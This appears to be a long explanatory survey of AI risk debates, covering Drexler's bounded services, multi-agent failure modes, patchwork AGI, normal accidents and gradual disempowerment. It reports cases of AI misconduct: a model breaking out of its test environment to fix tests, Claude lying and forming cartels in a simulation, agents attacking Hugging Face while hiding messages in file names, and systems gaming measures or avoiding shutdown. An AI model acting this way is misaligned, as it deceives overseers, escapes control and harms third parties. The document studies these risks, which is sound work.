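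Gwern also argues that taking actions helps a system think. It can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. For instance, a clinical trial that adapts to early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. An agent can also match any tool by only answering questions, provided it has learned when other actions don't help. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, since it is one of the owner's most effective resources.

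Much of Gwern's argument is compatible with Drexler's services, which aren't tools in Karnofsky's sense because they can take actions, such as driving a car or running an experiment. A program that chooses which medical scan to examine next, within ten minutes and a fixed budget, takes actions but is still bounded. The argument counts more against keeping the people in the drug example who read and approve things.

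Drexler expects AI to take over decisions that depend on speed, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He thinks leaders will keep strategic decisions, where quality matters more. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options for a leader with little time to choose from. This reduces delay, but keeping people in charge will still lead to worse decisions if, as in chess, they reliably pick worse options than the system would.

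Bounds may also be hard to enforce. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which had a limited task but broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

### When services are joined together

A collection of bounded services might not itself be bounded. Ngo thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he wrote and draw on much else he knew. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.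 Training might produce a good division, but the resulting parts might have no purpose that a person could name or test. Ngo argues that if those parts counted as services, the lobes of the human brain would too.

Shah had a similar doubt. In computer vision and language, systems that learned a whole task from data had beaten systems whose structure people had designed. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, but thought a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

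Someone or something also has to decide which services to use. Ngo imagines an overseer service that combines the others to carry out new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to see complex plans through. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

A company could also reach this point gradually. Its chief executive might take strategic advice from one AI system and have another carry it out. Once the executive can't improve on either system, the company has no reason to keep an executive. The combined systems may then run the company with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers the scenario more relevant than other threat models.

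Drexler denies that services must combine into a single agent. Game theory shows that a group of rational agents may not act as though it had one goal, and services can compete or criticise one another's work. A client can also consult one service and then its rival, which would be impossible if they were one system. Drexler also doubted that it made sense to train one undifferentiated system on conversation, driving and AI research, because these tasks have different inputs and measures of success. Large language models have weakened this argument, because a single model can now hold a conversation, write software and choose experiments. Drexler has since accepted that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

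Drexler's later essays put more weight on how people organise AI systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) argues that people can use advanced AI to make AI safe without having to trust it. In the process described in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective from around the start of 2026, several AI models propose competing plans and criticise them, and people choose between the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, while monitors look for problems so that people can revise the plan. Human institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon in much the same way, although no one person understood the whole project. Drexler thinks these opposing roles would also make it hard for AI systems to collude.

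Drexler still sees real risks, including reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its makers' aims. He regards both as problems for engineers and governments to solve, not as inevitable results of greater capability.

All this makes a good case that people *could* use very capable AI without handing control to an open-ended agent, but it gives less reason to think that they will. Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them, but in Ngo's example the shareholders have that power. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, an admirer of Drexler's work, says in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that this work leaves important questions underexplored, including when people might still want agents and how a world of bounded AI services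 could fail.

### The forecast in 2026

The spread of AI agents is weaker evidence against Drexler's forecast than it might seem. He expected people to want agents for particular tasks, and doubted only the value of self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. An agent that books a trip or fixes a software bug does its job and stops, so it fits his definition of a service. Many large firms are scaling up their use of agents, but some early adopters have found them most worthwhile in small, targeted jobs.

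AI research also looks more like Drexler's loop than one machine rewriting itself. The recent speed-up at Anthropic came from people working with many instances of general-purpose models, and OpenAI's automated research intern does well-defined tasks while staff set the priorities. Even forecasts of extreme change now involve large numbers of systems. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects "a vast population of superhuman AI agents" to invent new technologies and more powerful successors. But Cotra calls them a "fast-evolving AI civilization", which sounds much less bounded than Drexler's services.

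Drexler was less successful at predicting what the services would be made of. He imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Such systems still exist, but copies of one general-purpose model now do much of the work. Each copy keeps all of the model's abilities whatever its role, and a copy that reviews drug candidates may share the blind spots of the copy that proposed them. This is a serious problem for the safety case, because Drexler calls diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks.

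The jobs are also getting longer, as METR's time horizons show. A one-minute translation and a year-long project to build a company on a billion-dollar budget both have bounded time and resources. But a system running the company would have many more opportunities to gain by acquiring money, avoiding shutdown or misleading its supervisors. Drexler's argument that bounded tasks don't encourage such behaviour is therefore much stronger for the translation than for the company.

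Ngo thought in 2019 that services might be a good model of the early steps towards AGI, but a worse model of the later period, which worried him most. Events so far are consistent with that view but can't yet show whether he was right about the later period. People still set the priorities at OpenAI and run large companies. If they hand over those decisions to AI because their own judgement has become the weak point, as it did in chess, Ngo's account will have proved more accurate than Drexler's.

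## The case that interaction is itself a source of danger

The dispute over Drexler's services was mostly about whether people could keep them bounded, and whether combining them would recreate the agent he hoped to avoid. Other researchers think AI systems could do serious harm together even if each stayed within its bounds. On this view, developers who test and correct systems one at a time will miss harms that arise only when systems interact.

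An AI system that follows its owner's wishes perfectly has no particular reason to consider anybody else's. If two farmers draw water from the same river, two obedient irrigation programs can run it dry. Hammond and colleagues argue that faithful agents are therefore not enough to prevent conflict between people whose interests differ. They also warn that errors people would tolerate in one system can compound across many. Suppose a job passes through 100 programs, each of which gets its part right 99% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

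$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests, makes the stronger claim that tests of single agents cannot predict effects such as collusion and cascading failure. Someone who knew how many programs were in the chain could predict the trouble, as with the home batteries that all charge at once, but the person testing a program seldom knows which others it will work with, or how many.

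### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues set out to catalogue harms from interaction, leaving out any that one system could cause in much the same way. Their simplest case is miscoordination between agents with the same goal. Two warehouse robots trying to get the same order packed might each wait for the other to leave the aisle. Miscoordination can get worse when several systems learn at once, because it is hard to tell whose action produced a good or bad result. Communication usually helps, because one agent can announce its plan for the others to follow, and agents with the same goal have no reason to lie to each other. Miscoordination should therefore shrink as AI improves, except where decisions are too fast or too complicated to discuss.

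The paper defines conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Wars and lawsuits usually qualify, as does overfishing a lake. In one of the paper's milder examples, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If every diner's assistant did this, restaurants would turn people away and then sit half empty.

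Collusion is cooperation between parties that people wanted to compete. Pricing programs at rival petrol stations might learn that each price cut leads to another, and keep prices high without exchanging messages. It is hard to say that such simple programs intend anything, and laws written for human conspirators may not cover them.

More capable AI systems may still conflict or collude. A program that is better at bargaining or predicting a rival's prices may take more from other people on its owner's behalf.

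Hammond and colleagues then identify seven factors that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example with specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One system knows something relevant that another does not | A dealer's sales program has proof that a used car is sound, but the buyer's program cannot verify it and refuses a fair price. |
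| Network effects | The pattern of connections changes what the whole group does | A faulty flood forecast enters an insurer's pricing program, whose higher premiums lead a bank's program to refuse mortgages. |
| Selection pressures | Developers and users keep the systems that do best against others | A firm tries several haggling programs and keeps the one that bluffs most, because it gets the lowest prices. |
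| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to one another may never settle down | Bidding programs in an advertising auction keep adjusting to one another, so rules meant to reward honest bids stop working. |
| Commitment and trust | Systems cannot make believable promises, or make promises that nobody can cancel | The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated, leaving little chance to stop a mistaken launch. |
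| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | One program plans experiments, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises them, so together they could develop a poison. |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction gives attackers new methods and targets | Booking programs at a pharmacy, a car park and a gym each reveal one harmless fact, from which an attacker works out a customer's illness. |

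The Soviet system existed, and researchers studying bidding programs have found the instability, but the flood forecast, the haggling and the leaked illness are only illustrations. The factors also overlap. Missing information might start a conflict, fast reactions might escalate it, and a lack of trust might then prevent a settlement.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Drexler hoped that a network of services would make a general agent unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a similar network could itself become a general intelligence without anyone deciding to build one. They call this patchwork AGI, in which general capability first appears across a network of agents that each lack it.

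In the financial-report example, one agent coordinates three others that have different tools. Suppose the firm's clients then ask for legal advice, and the coordinator finds a legal agent elsewhere on the network. A tax agent joins the next month, and a translator later. Each addition is an ordinary purchase, but eventually the network can do most of the work of an office full of people.

This requires agents with complementary skills. Tomašev and colleagues expect such agents to persist because a leading model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper ones that are good enough. It also requires a way to send each task to the right agent, which is the job of an orchestrator like the coordinator in the example. Finally, the agents must be able to communicate easily. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already let agents find and use one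 another's tools, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

The network will stay sparse if agents remain hard to connect, but if connecting them becomes very easy, it could grow more complex faster than people can build safeguards for it. A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden jump in capability by using the agents' existing skills in new ways. People might do some of what the agents can't, such as physical jobs, while the agents set the objectives.

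A company that trains one general model can test it before release. A patchwork of specialised systems might have no single developer and no release date, so nobody would know when to test it. Tomašev and colleagues, who propose containing such networks in supervised markets, say the main sign to watch for is a network that routinely solves problems in many subjects that none of its members can solve alone. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable, busy clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores". A sudden improvement would be more worrying if the group was also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

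These signs would be hard to use, because ordinary systems can show them too. The financial-report team already solves a problem that no member can solve alone, because its tools are divided among the members. A stable, busy cluster might only be processing card payments. Identifying a general intelligence would therefore depend almost entirely on how wide a range of subjects counts as general, and the paper gives no figure for this.

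Tomašev and colleagues based their view that AI abilities are patchy partly on most models having time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but the leading models' horizons are now several times longer than that. A patchwork adds less as single models become more capable. Anthropic reported in 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and answers, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This makes a patchwork with an orchestrator more plausible, for now, than one that forms by itself.

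### Normal accidents

A network can cause a disaster without general intelligence. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where each fault was fairly ordinary. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, while the control panel made it appear shut. The operators were misled about how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency cooling.

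Perrow thought such accidents come from complex interaction combined with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. Coupling is tight when one step quickly follows another, with no slack to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the class can wait a week. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because it is easy to predict what the water will do if the wall breaks. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such a system "normal" because he thought they were built into it, though they may be rare.

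The usual remedies also work less well when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. Its complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to investigate, but its tight coupling calls for fast, rehearsed responses, and an organisation will struggle to provide both. Alarms and backup devices help, but each is another part that can interact with the rest.

Networks of fast automated systems are likely to score high on both counts. A group of $n$ systems contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might affect each other, which is 45 pairs for 10 systems and 499,500 for 1,000. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make networks larger, denser and faster. Competition, for example, pushes trading programs to act faster than their human supervisors can. Keeping a person in charge may not provide much slack. In Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing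 both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

Perrow's theory therefore predicts that some serious failures will begin with small faults that would not cause alarm in a test of any single system, and that these failures will be worst where people can't pause the network. It also implies that a compulsory delay may sometimes do more good than another automated monitor. In the imagined bread shortage, the pricing, delivery and credit programs interacted in complex ways, but the shortage took weeks to develop, so a bank manager could have restored the shops' overdrafts or a council could have sent a lorry. They would not have had time to do so if the programs had done the same damage within an hour.

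Perrow classified industries by judgement, not measurement, and after any disaster people can easily decide that the system was complex and tightly coupled all along. Researchers led by Todd La Porte at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to have both features, and found remarkably few serious accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed Perrow's main example. A relief valve had stuck open in the same way at another American plant 18 months earlier, and communicating that warning better might have prevented the meltdown. The theory is more useful for comparing two designs, by asking which has more slack, than for forecasting how often either will fail.

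### How careful agents can lose

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats warned of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and return with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. They fear that AI agents will face the same choice without the fines and reputations that restrain people.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a boat earns £500 by fishing, but each boat that fishes also costs every boat in the harbour £10, because disturbing the whales drives away tourists. If $k$ boats fish, each of them makes $500 - 10k$ pounds, and each boat that turns back loses $10k$ pounds.

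| Boats that fish | Result for each boat that fishes | Result for each boat that turns back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | £0 |
| 10 | £400 | −£100 |
| 50 | £0 | −£500 |
| 100 | −£500 | – |

The captains as a group do best if they all turn back. But any captain who fishes instead gains £490, however many others are fishing. If they all fish, each ends up £500 worse off than if they had all turned back.

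Incentives alone don't amount to selection. If the captains never change their habits and nobody replaces them, the same ten boats will fish every season. Restraint dies out only if people copy the successful boats or buy more of them. Suppose the ratio of boats that fish to boats that turn back starts at 10 to 90 and grows by 20% each season. Boats that fish will then make up half the fleet after about 12 seasons and 90% after about 24. A population of AI agents could change much faster, because an owner can replace an agent in seconds.

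Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar pressure in markets for agents. Safety checks use computing power and take time, so an agent that runs them may cost more and respond more slowly than one that doesn't. Customers who can't tell which agents run the checks will tend to buy the cheaper ones.

Training can also reward the wrong behaviour. Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a simulated business contest in which Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared once the company removed that training. Anderson also worries that when developers shut down groups of misbehaving agents, the groups that survive will tend to be the most persistent and the best at hiding.

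The harbour has no harbourmaster, but most agents have owners who are subject to laws and care about their reputations. A fine of more than £490 would make turning back the better choice. If inspectors caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed £4,900. For AI agents, the difficulty is likely to be deciding whom to fine. Hammond and colleagues note that courts have little precedent on what users and developers should expect an agent to do, so in some cases nobody may be liable. Customers can also favour restraint when they can recognise it. A bank, for example, might well pay more for a careful agent to handle its accounts.

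### Asking for a mechanism

Emergence is a name for group behaviour that no member shows alone, so it can't also be the cause of that behaviour. People often treat it as the cause when they explain the dangers of interaction. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that AI agents could develop unintended properties "because of a phenomenon called emergence". Some traffic jams form with no accident or roadworks ahead. They happen because each driver reacts late and brakes a little harder than the driver in front, until somebody has to stop. Anyone who knows this can predict that longer gaps between cars will help. A threat model needs the same kind of detail about what each system responds to, how the effect spreads and what would stop it.

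SIPRI does better on cyber conflict, where it describes a spiral of escalating attacks by both sides. Suppose each reaction is $g$ times as large as the action that provoked it. If $g$ is less than 1, a first attack of size 1 leads to a total of

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

The total is 2 when $g = 0.5$ and 10 when $g = 0.9$. If $g$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. So a small increase in how strongly systems react can turn a contained dispute into a runaway one. Weaker reactions or a pause could prevent this.

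Correlated failure has an equally clear mechanism. If three independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only one error in 1,000 will get past all three. If the checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, as many as one in ten could get past. Incompatible conventions, chains of small errors and the replacement of careful agents by careless ones also have mechanisms that can be checked step by step.

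Normal accident theory identifies the conditions in which small faults can combine, but an engineer still has to find which faults could do so in a particular network. The patchwork hypothesis explains how a network could acquire a wide range of abilities, since an orchestrator can send each task to an agent that can do it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that groups such as companies can have motives that differ from their members', but sending tasks to the right agents doesn't explain how a network would acquire such a motive.

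Hammond and colleagues' account of emergent agency has the same gap. In the chemistry example, one program's output is the next one's input, so it is easy to see where the new ability comes from. They also imagine moderation bots that together shift the politics of a whole population, although each bot only filters posts or tries to increase engagement. They do not explain how these separate actions would produce the shift. They call the subject speculative and knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

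During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson reports that they used file names in a software installation tool as a hidden message board and borrowed one another's methods of attack. One agent justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it. In *AI: the swarm is here*, the Substack writer baronca writes that such agents needed an objective, useful capabilities, openings to exploit and a way to pass information. None of these requires a central mind, and engineers can look for each of them.

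Interaction may not have started the misconduct. Anderson thinks the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board helped misconduct spread and succeed among agents that were already unsafe. The agents were also general-purpose models, able to invent a new use for a file name. A petrol-pricing program couldn't do that, although it could still respond to a rival's prices.

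## Slow loss of human control, and the view that institutions will adapt

Some researchers worry less about harms that people would notice within weeks, such as a bread shortage, than about a loss of control that could take decades. In this scenario, AI systems do useful work and people hand over one decision after another, with no clear moment when they lose control. Others also expect AI to change society slowly, but think this will give people time to adapt.

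### Getting what can be measured

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a decline of this kind in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). This half does not assume that AI systems seek influence for themselves, a possibility the second half covers. Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

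One of Christiano's examples is a police force that uses AI systems to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first the systems send patrols to the right streets, and crime falls along with the reports. When the easy gains run out, a system lengthens the reporting form, which also lowers the number. Once somebody notices, the force switches to a survey of how safe people feel, and another system raises the scores by keeping bad news from residents. Christiano thinks people will be able to fix such measures for a while, but that the fixes will eventually become too complicated for them to work out. He expects them to automate that job too and judge the results by another measure.

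Christiano calls this slow loss of control "going out with a whimper", and he expects much the same in other areas. For example, investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who merely convince them that they have had an effect. Meanwhile, people may be getting richer, and experts will reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals.

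Organisations have always pursued flawed measures of success, and Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. He makes the more serious claim that people will lose the ability to correct the resulting errors. The essay makes this plausible, but offers no evidence of how close people are to losing this ability.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, centres on competition. "Multipolar" means power is divided among several companies or states. In one of Critch's stories, technology firms sell software that advises managers and soon does their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another until they can run without outside help, forming what Critch calls a production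 web. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too many people depend on them, for anyone to shut them down. People eventually run out of farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off,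 the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that roles and market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, explain these processes better than the actions of particular firms.

The idea is close to what the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call structural risk. Structural risks arise because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. If Critch is right, correcting or closing one company will not be enough, because a competitor will take its place. He would also reduce the competitive pressure between companies.

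Critch's story needs either systems with the wrong aims or an account of how people lose the power to protect resources they depend on. A fully automated company whose systems faithfully served its shareholders could produce as cheaply as any other, and its shareholders, who need drinking water, would not want it to use up the supply. Critch's companies do not serve their shareholders faithfully, because their real objectives are opaque patterns left over from training on productive business practices. Competition alone could still exhaust a shared resource, as when two obedient irrigation programs empty one river, but shareholders and voters would have strong reasons to prevent that while they had the power.

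### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need people's work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people's work.

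Suppose a country earns much of its income from a port. The dockers can stop trade by going on strike, so the port company pays them well. The government lives mostly on taxes from wages, so it pays for schools and hospitals that keep workers productive. AI could weaken these ties one at a time:

1. The company buys automated cranes because a rival port has them. Trade grows, but a strike no longer stops it.
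2. The dockers earn less and spend less. Local businesses look for other customers, and the port company is the largest one left.
3. The government now gets most of its revenue from the company's profits. It has more to lose by annoying the company than by neglecting the dockers.
4. The dockers can still vote and protest. But ministers rely on AI systems to draft the laws, and automated surveillance lets the police break up a protest early, without officers who might have refused the order.

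Each decision makes sense to the people who take it, and every AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

The third step has a precedent in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that these states depend less on their citizens and can use their wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. The effect is not inevitable, since Norway has a great deal of oil and a stable democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and the dockers' country might have weaker institutions.

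Culture has depended on people too, since a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread even if the people who believe it do badly. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

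Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because influence between institutions can spread harm as easily as good. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes an automated port and pays every docker an income, the dockers are no longer poor, but they now depend on a government that doesn't need them. People may even become less useful before AI replaces them, because they have little reason to spend years learning a skill that AI is about to take over. Grey and Segerie use the term "enfeeblement" for a related danger, in which people come to rely on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

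Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

### A calculation of how firms could be replaced

Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist automation will eventually lose their place to others who don't. A simple calculation shows how slowly this could begin. Suppose automated firms produce 10% of a country's output and grow by 10% a year, while all other firms grow by 3%. After $t$ years, the automated firms' share is

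$$s(t) = \frac{0.1 \times 1.10^t}{0.1 \times 1.10^t + 0.9 \times 1.03^t}$$

| Year | Output of automated firms | Output of other firms | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 20 | 67 | 163 | 29% |
| 50 | 1,174 | 395 | 75% |

No firm has to fail for this to happen. The other firms produce more than four times as much at the end as at the start, so their workers could be much better off. This would be relative disempowerment at most. It would become absolute only if the automated firms used up something that can't grow at 10% a year, such as land.

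The result depends mostly on the gap in growth rates lasting for 50 years. If automated firms grew by 6.5%, which halves the gap, their share after 50 years would be 37%. If the gap closed after 20 years, because demand ran out or the other firms caught up, the share would stay at 29%. The calculation also assumes that no firm switches between the two groups, although a conventional firm that is losing market share has a strong reason to automate. If firms producing 2% of conventional output automated each year, the automated share would reach about 62% after 20 years.

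Automated firms could also gain a larger share of output without people losing control of them, since pension funds could own the firms and elected governments could tax and regulate them. The calculation supports the claim that competition can replace one kind of firm with another, but it doesn't show that people would lose control of the firms that win.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual disempowerment could be permanent without any single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slow process that does end in disaster. She calls this accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller harms weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She distinguishes it from decisive risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ruins humanity's future.

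In her scenario, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers use networks of household devices against power grids, and surveillance has damaged trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A government facing these problems might lose control after a blackout that an earlier government would have dealt with in a week.

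Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total is not. But while climate scientists can measure the gas in the air, nobody has a comparable measure of how much strain a society can take. She leaves it to other research to find the critical thresholds, so the scenario can't show how close any country is to one.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society profoundly but under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

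Their prediction rests on how technologies spread. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor. Next, early users try the products, perhaps by building simple apps. Finally, organisations and laws change to suit the technology. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Electricity took decades to transform factories because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until owners redesigned the whole building around many small motors.

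*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to the essay, gives the more recent case of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Since AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, people have many chances to intervene between its development and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because a better design doesn't remove limits outside the system.

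Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right aims. They propose mostly familiar methods, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process automatically, and limiting each system to the access it needs. They expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

For the harms that get through, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand damage and recover from it. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how people dealt with computer worms by improving browsers, installing patches faster and paying for reports of security flaws, without restricting access to computers. The essay argues that keeping dangerous AI models out of circulation might gain only a few months, because freely available models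 are not far behind the best ones.

Slow adoption protects less against some harms than others. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Someone who wants an AI companion doesn't have to wait either, and Kapoor and Narayanan's guide counts companions among the developments that surprised most observers. The cultural part of gradual disempowerment could therefore move faster than the economic part.

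Institutions that are slow to adopt AI can also be slow to protect people from it. A government that can't modernise air traffic control may also be slow to replace a tax system based on wages. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They urge policymakers to improve it but do not predict that this will happen.

The two views conflict less than they first appear to, since both are about what happens after people put AI to use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise holds that much of managing gradual loss of control happens at that stage, through how societies integrate AI and whether people's needs are met. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for AI that could replace people in much of their work within a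 few decades, which Narayanan and Kapoor seem to allow for. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what would follow the world they describe. The later stages of gradual disempowerment, in which AI can do nearly everything people do, may well belong to that later period.

### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Some of the sharpest criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from people who also worry about AI catastrophe. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by extreme concentration of power. The main dispute is about ownership. If obedient machines do all the work, their owners receive the income and decide what the machines do. The dockers could own shares in the port, have AI systems invest for them and vote for a government that taxes the profits. If they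 still lost their influence, it would be because the machines had disobeyed or a few people had seized the wealth and power, and both dangers are already familiar.

The authors replied that shares and pensions depend on a state that enforces property rights. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. They also doubt that formal authority amounts to control, since Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in them. This comparison gives them limited support, because English kings noticed that they were losing their powers. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and a later revolution drove out James II. The point about pensions is stronger, but it shows only that people would be more exposed to a bad government if they had one.

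Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system with good aims might give them more effective control over their situation. He suggests that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they appear, whereas the first clear signs of an AI takeover might come too late. This is an advantage of slow problems, provided people still have enough influence to act when they recognise one.

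In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argued that corrigible AI, which lets the people responsible correct it or shut it down, would solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Even if people can stop an AI system, competition may make it too expensive to do so. The port company's managers, for instance, might be able to stop their cranes at any moment but never do it because the ships would go to the rival port.

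In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, which also applies to Kasirzadeh. He argues that in both accounts each change reinforces the danger while people mostly look on, whereas history suggests they would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely. He thinks that fear of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists, and calls this a social singularity.

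Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect automated policing to make it much harder. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed them to write, and gradual disempowerment would remove that kind of leverage. His objection therefore applies most strongly to the early stages, while people's work is still needed.

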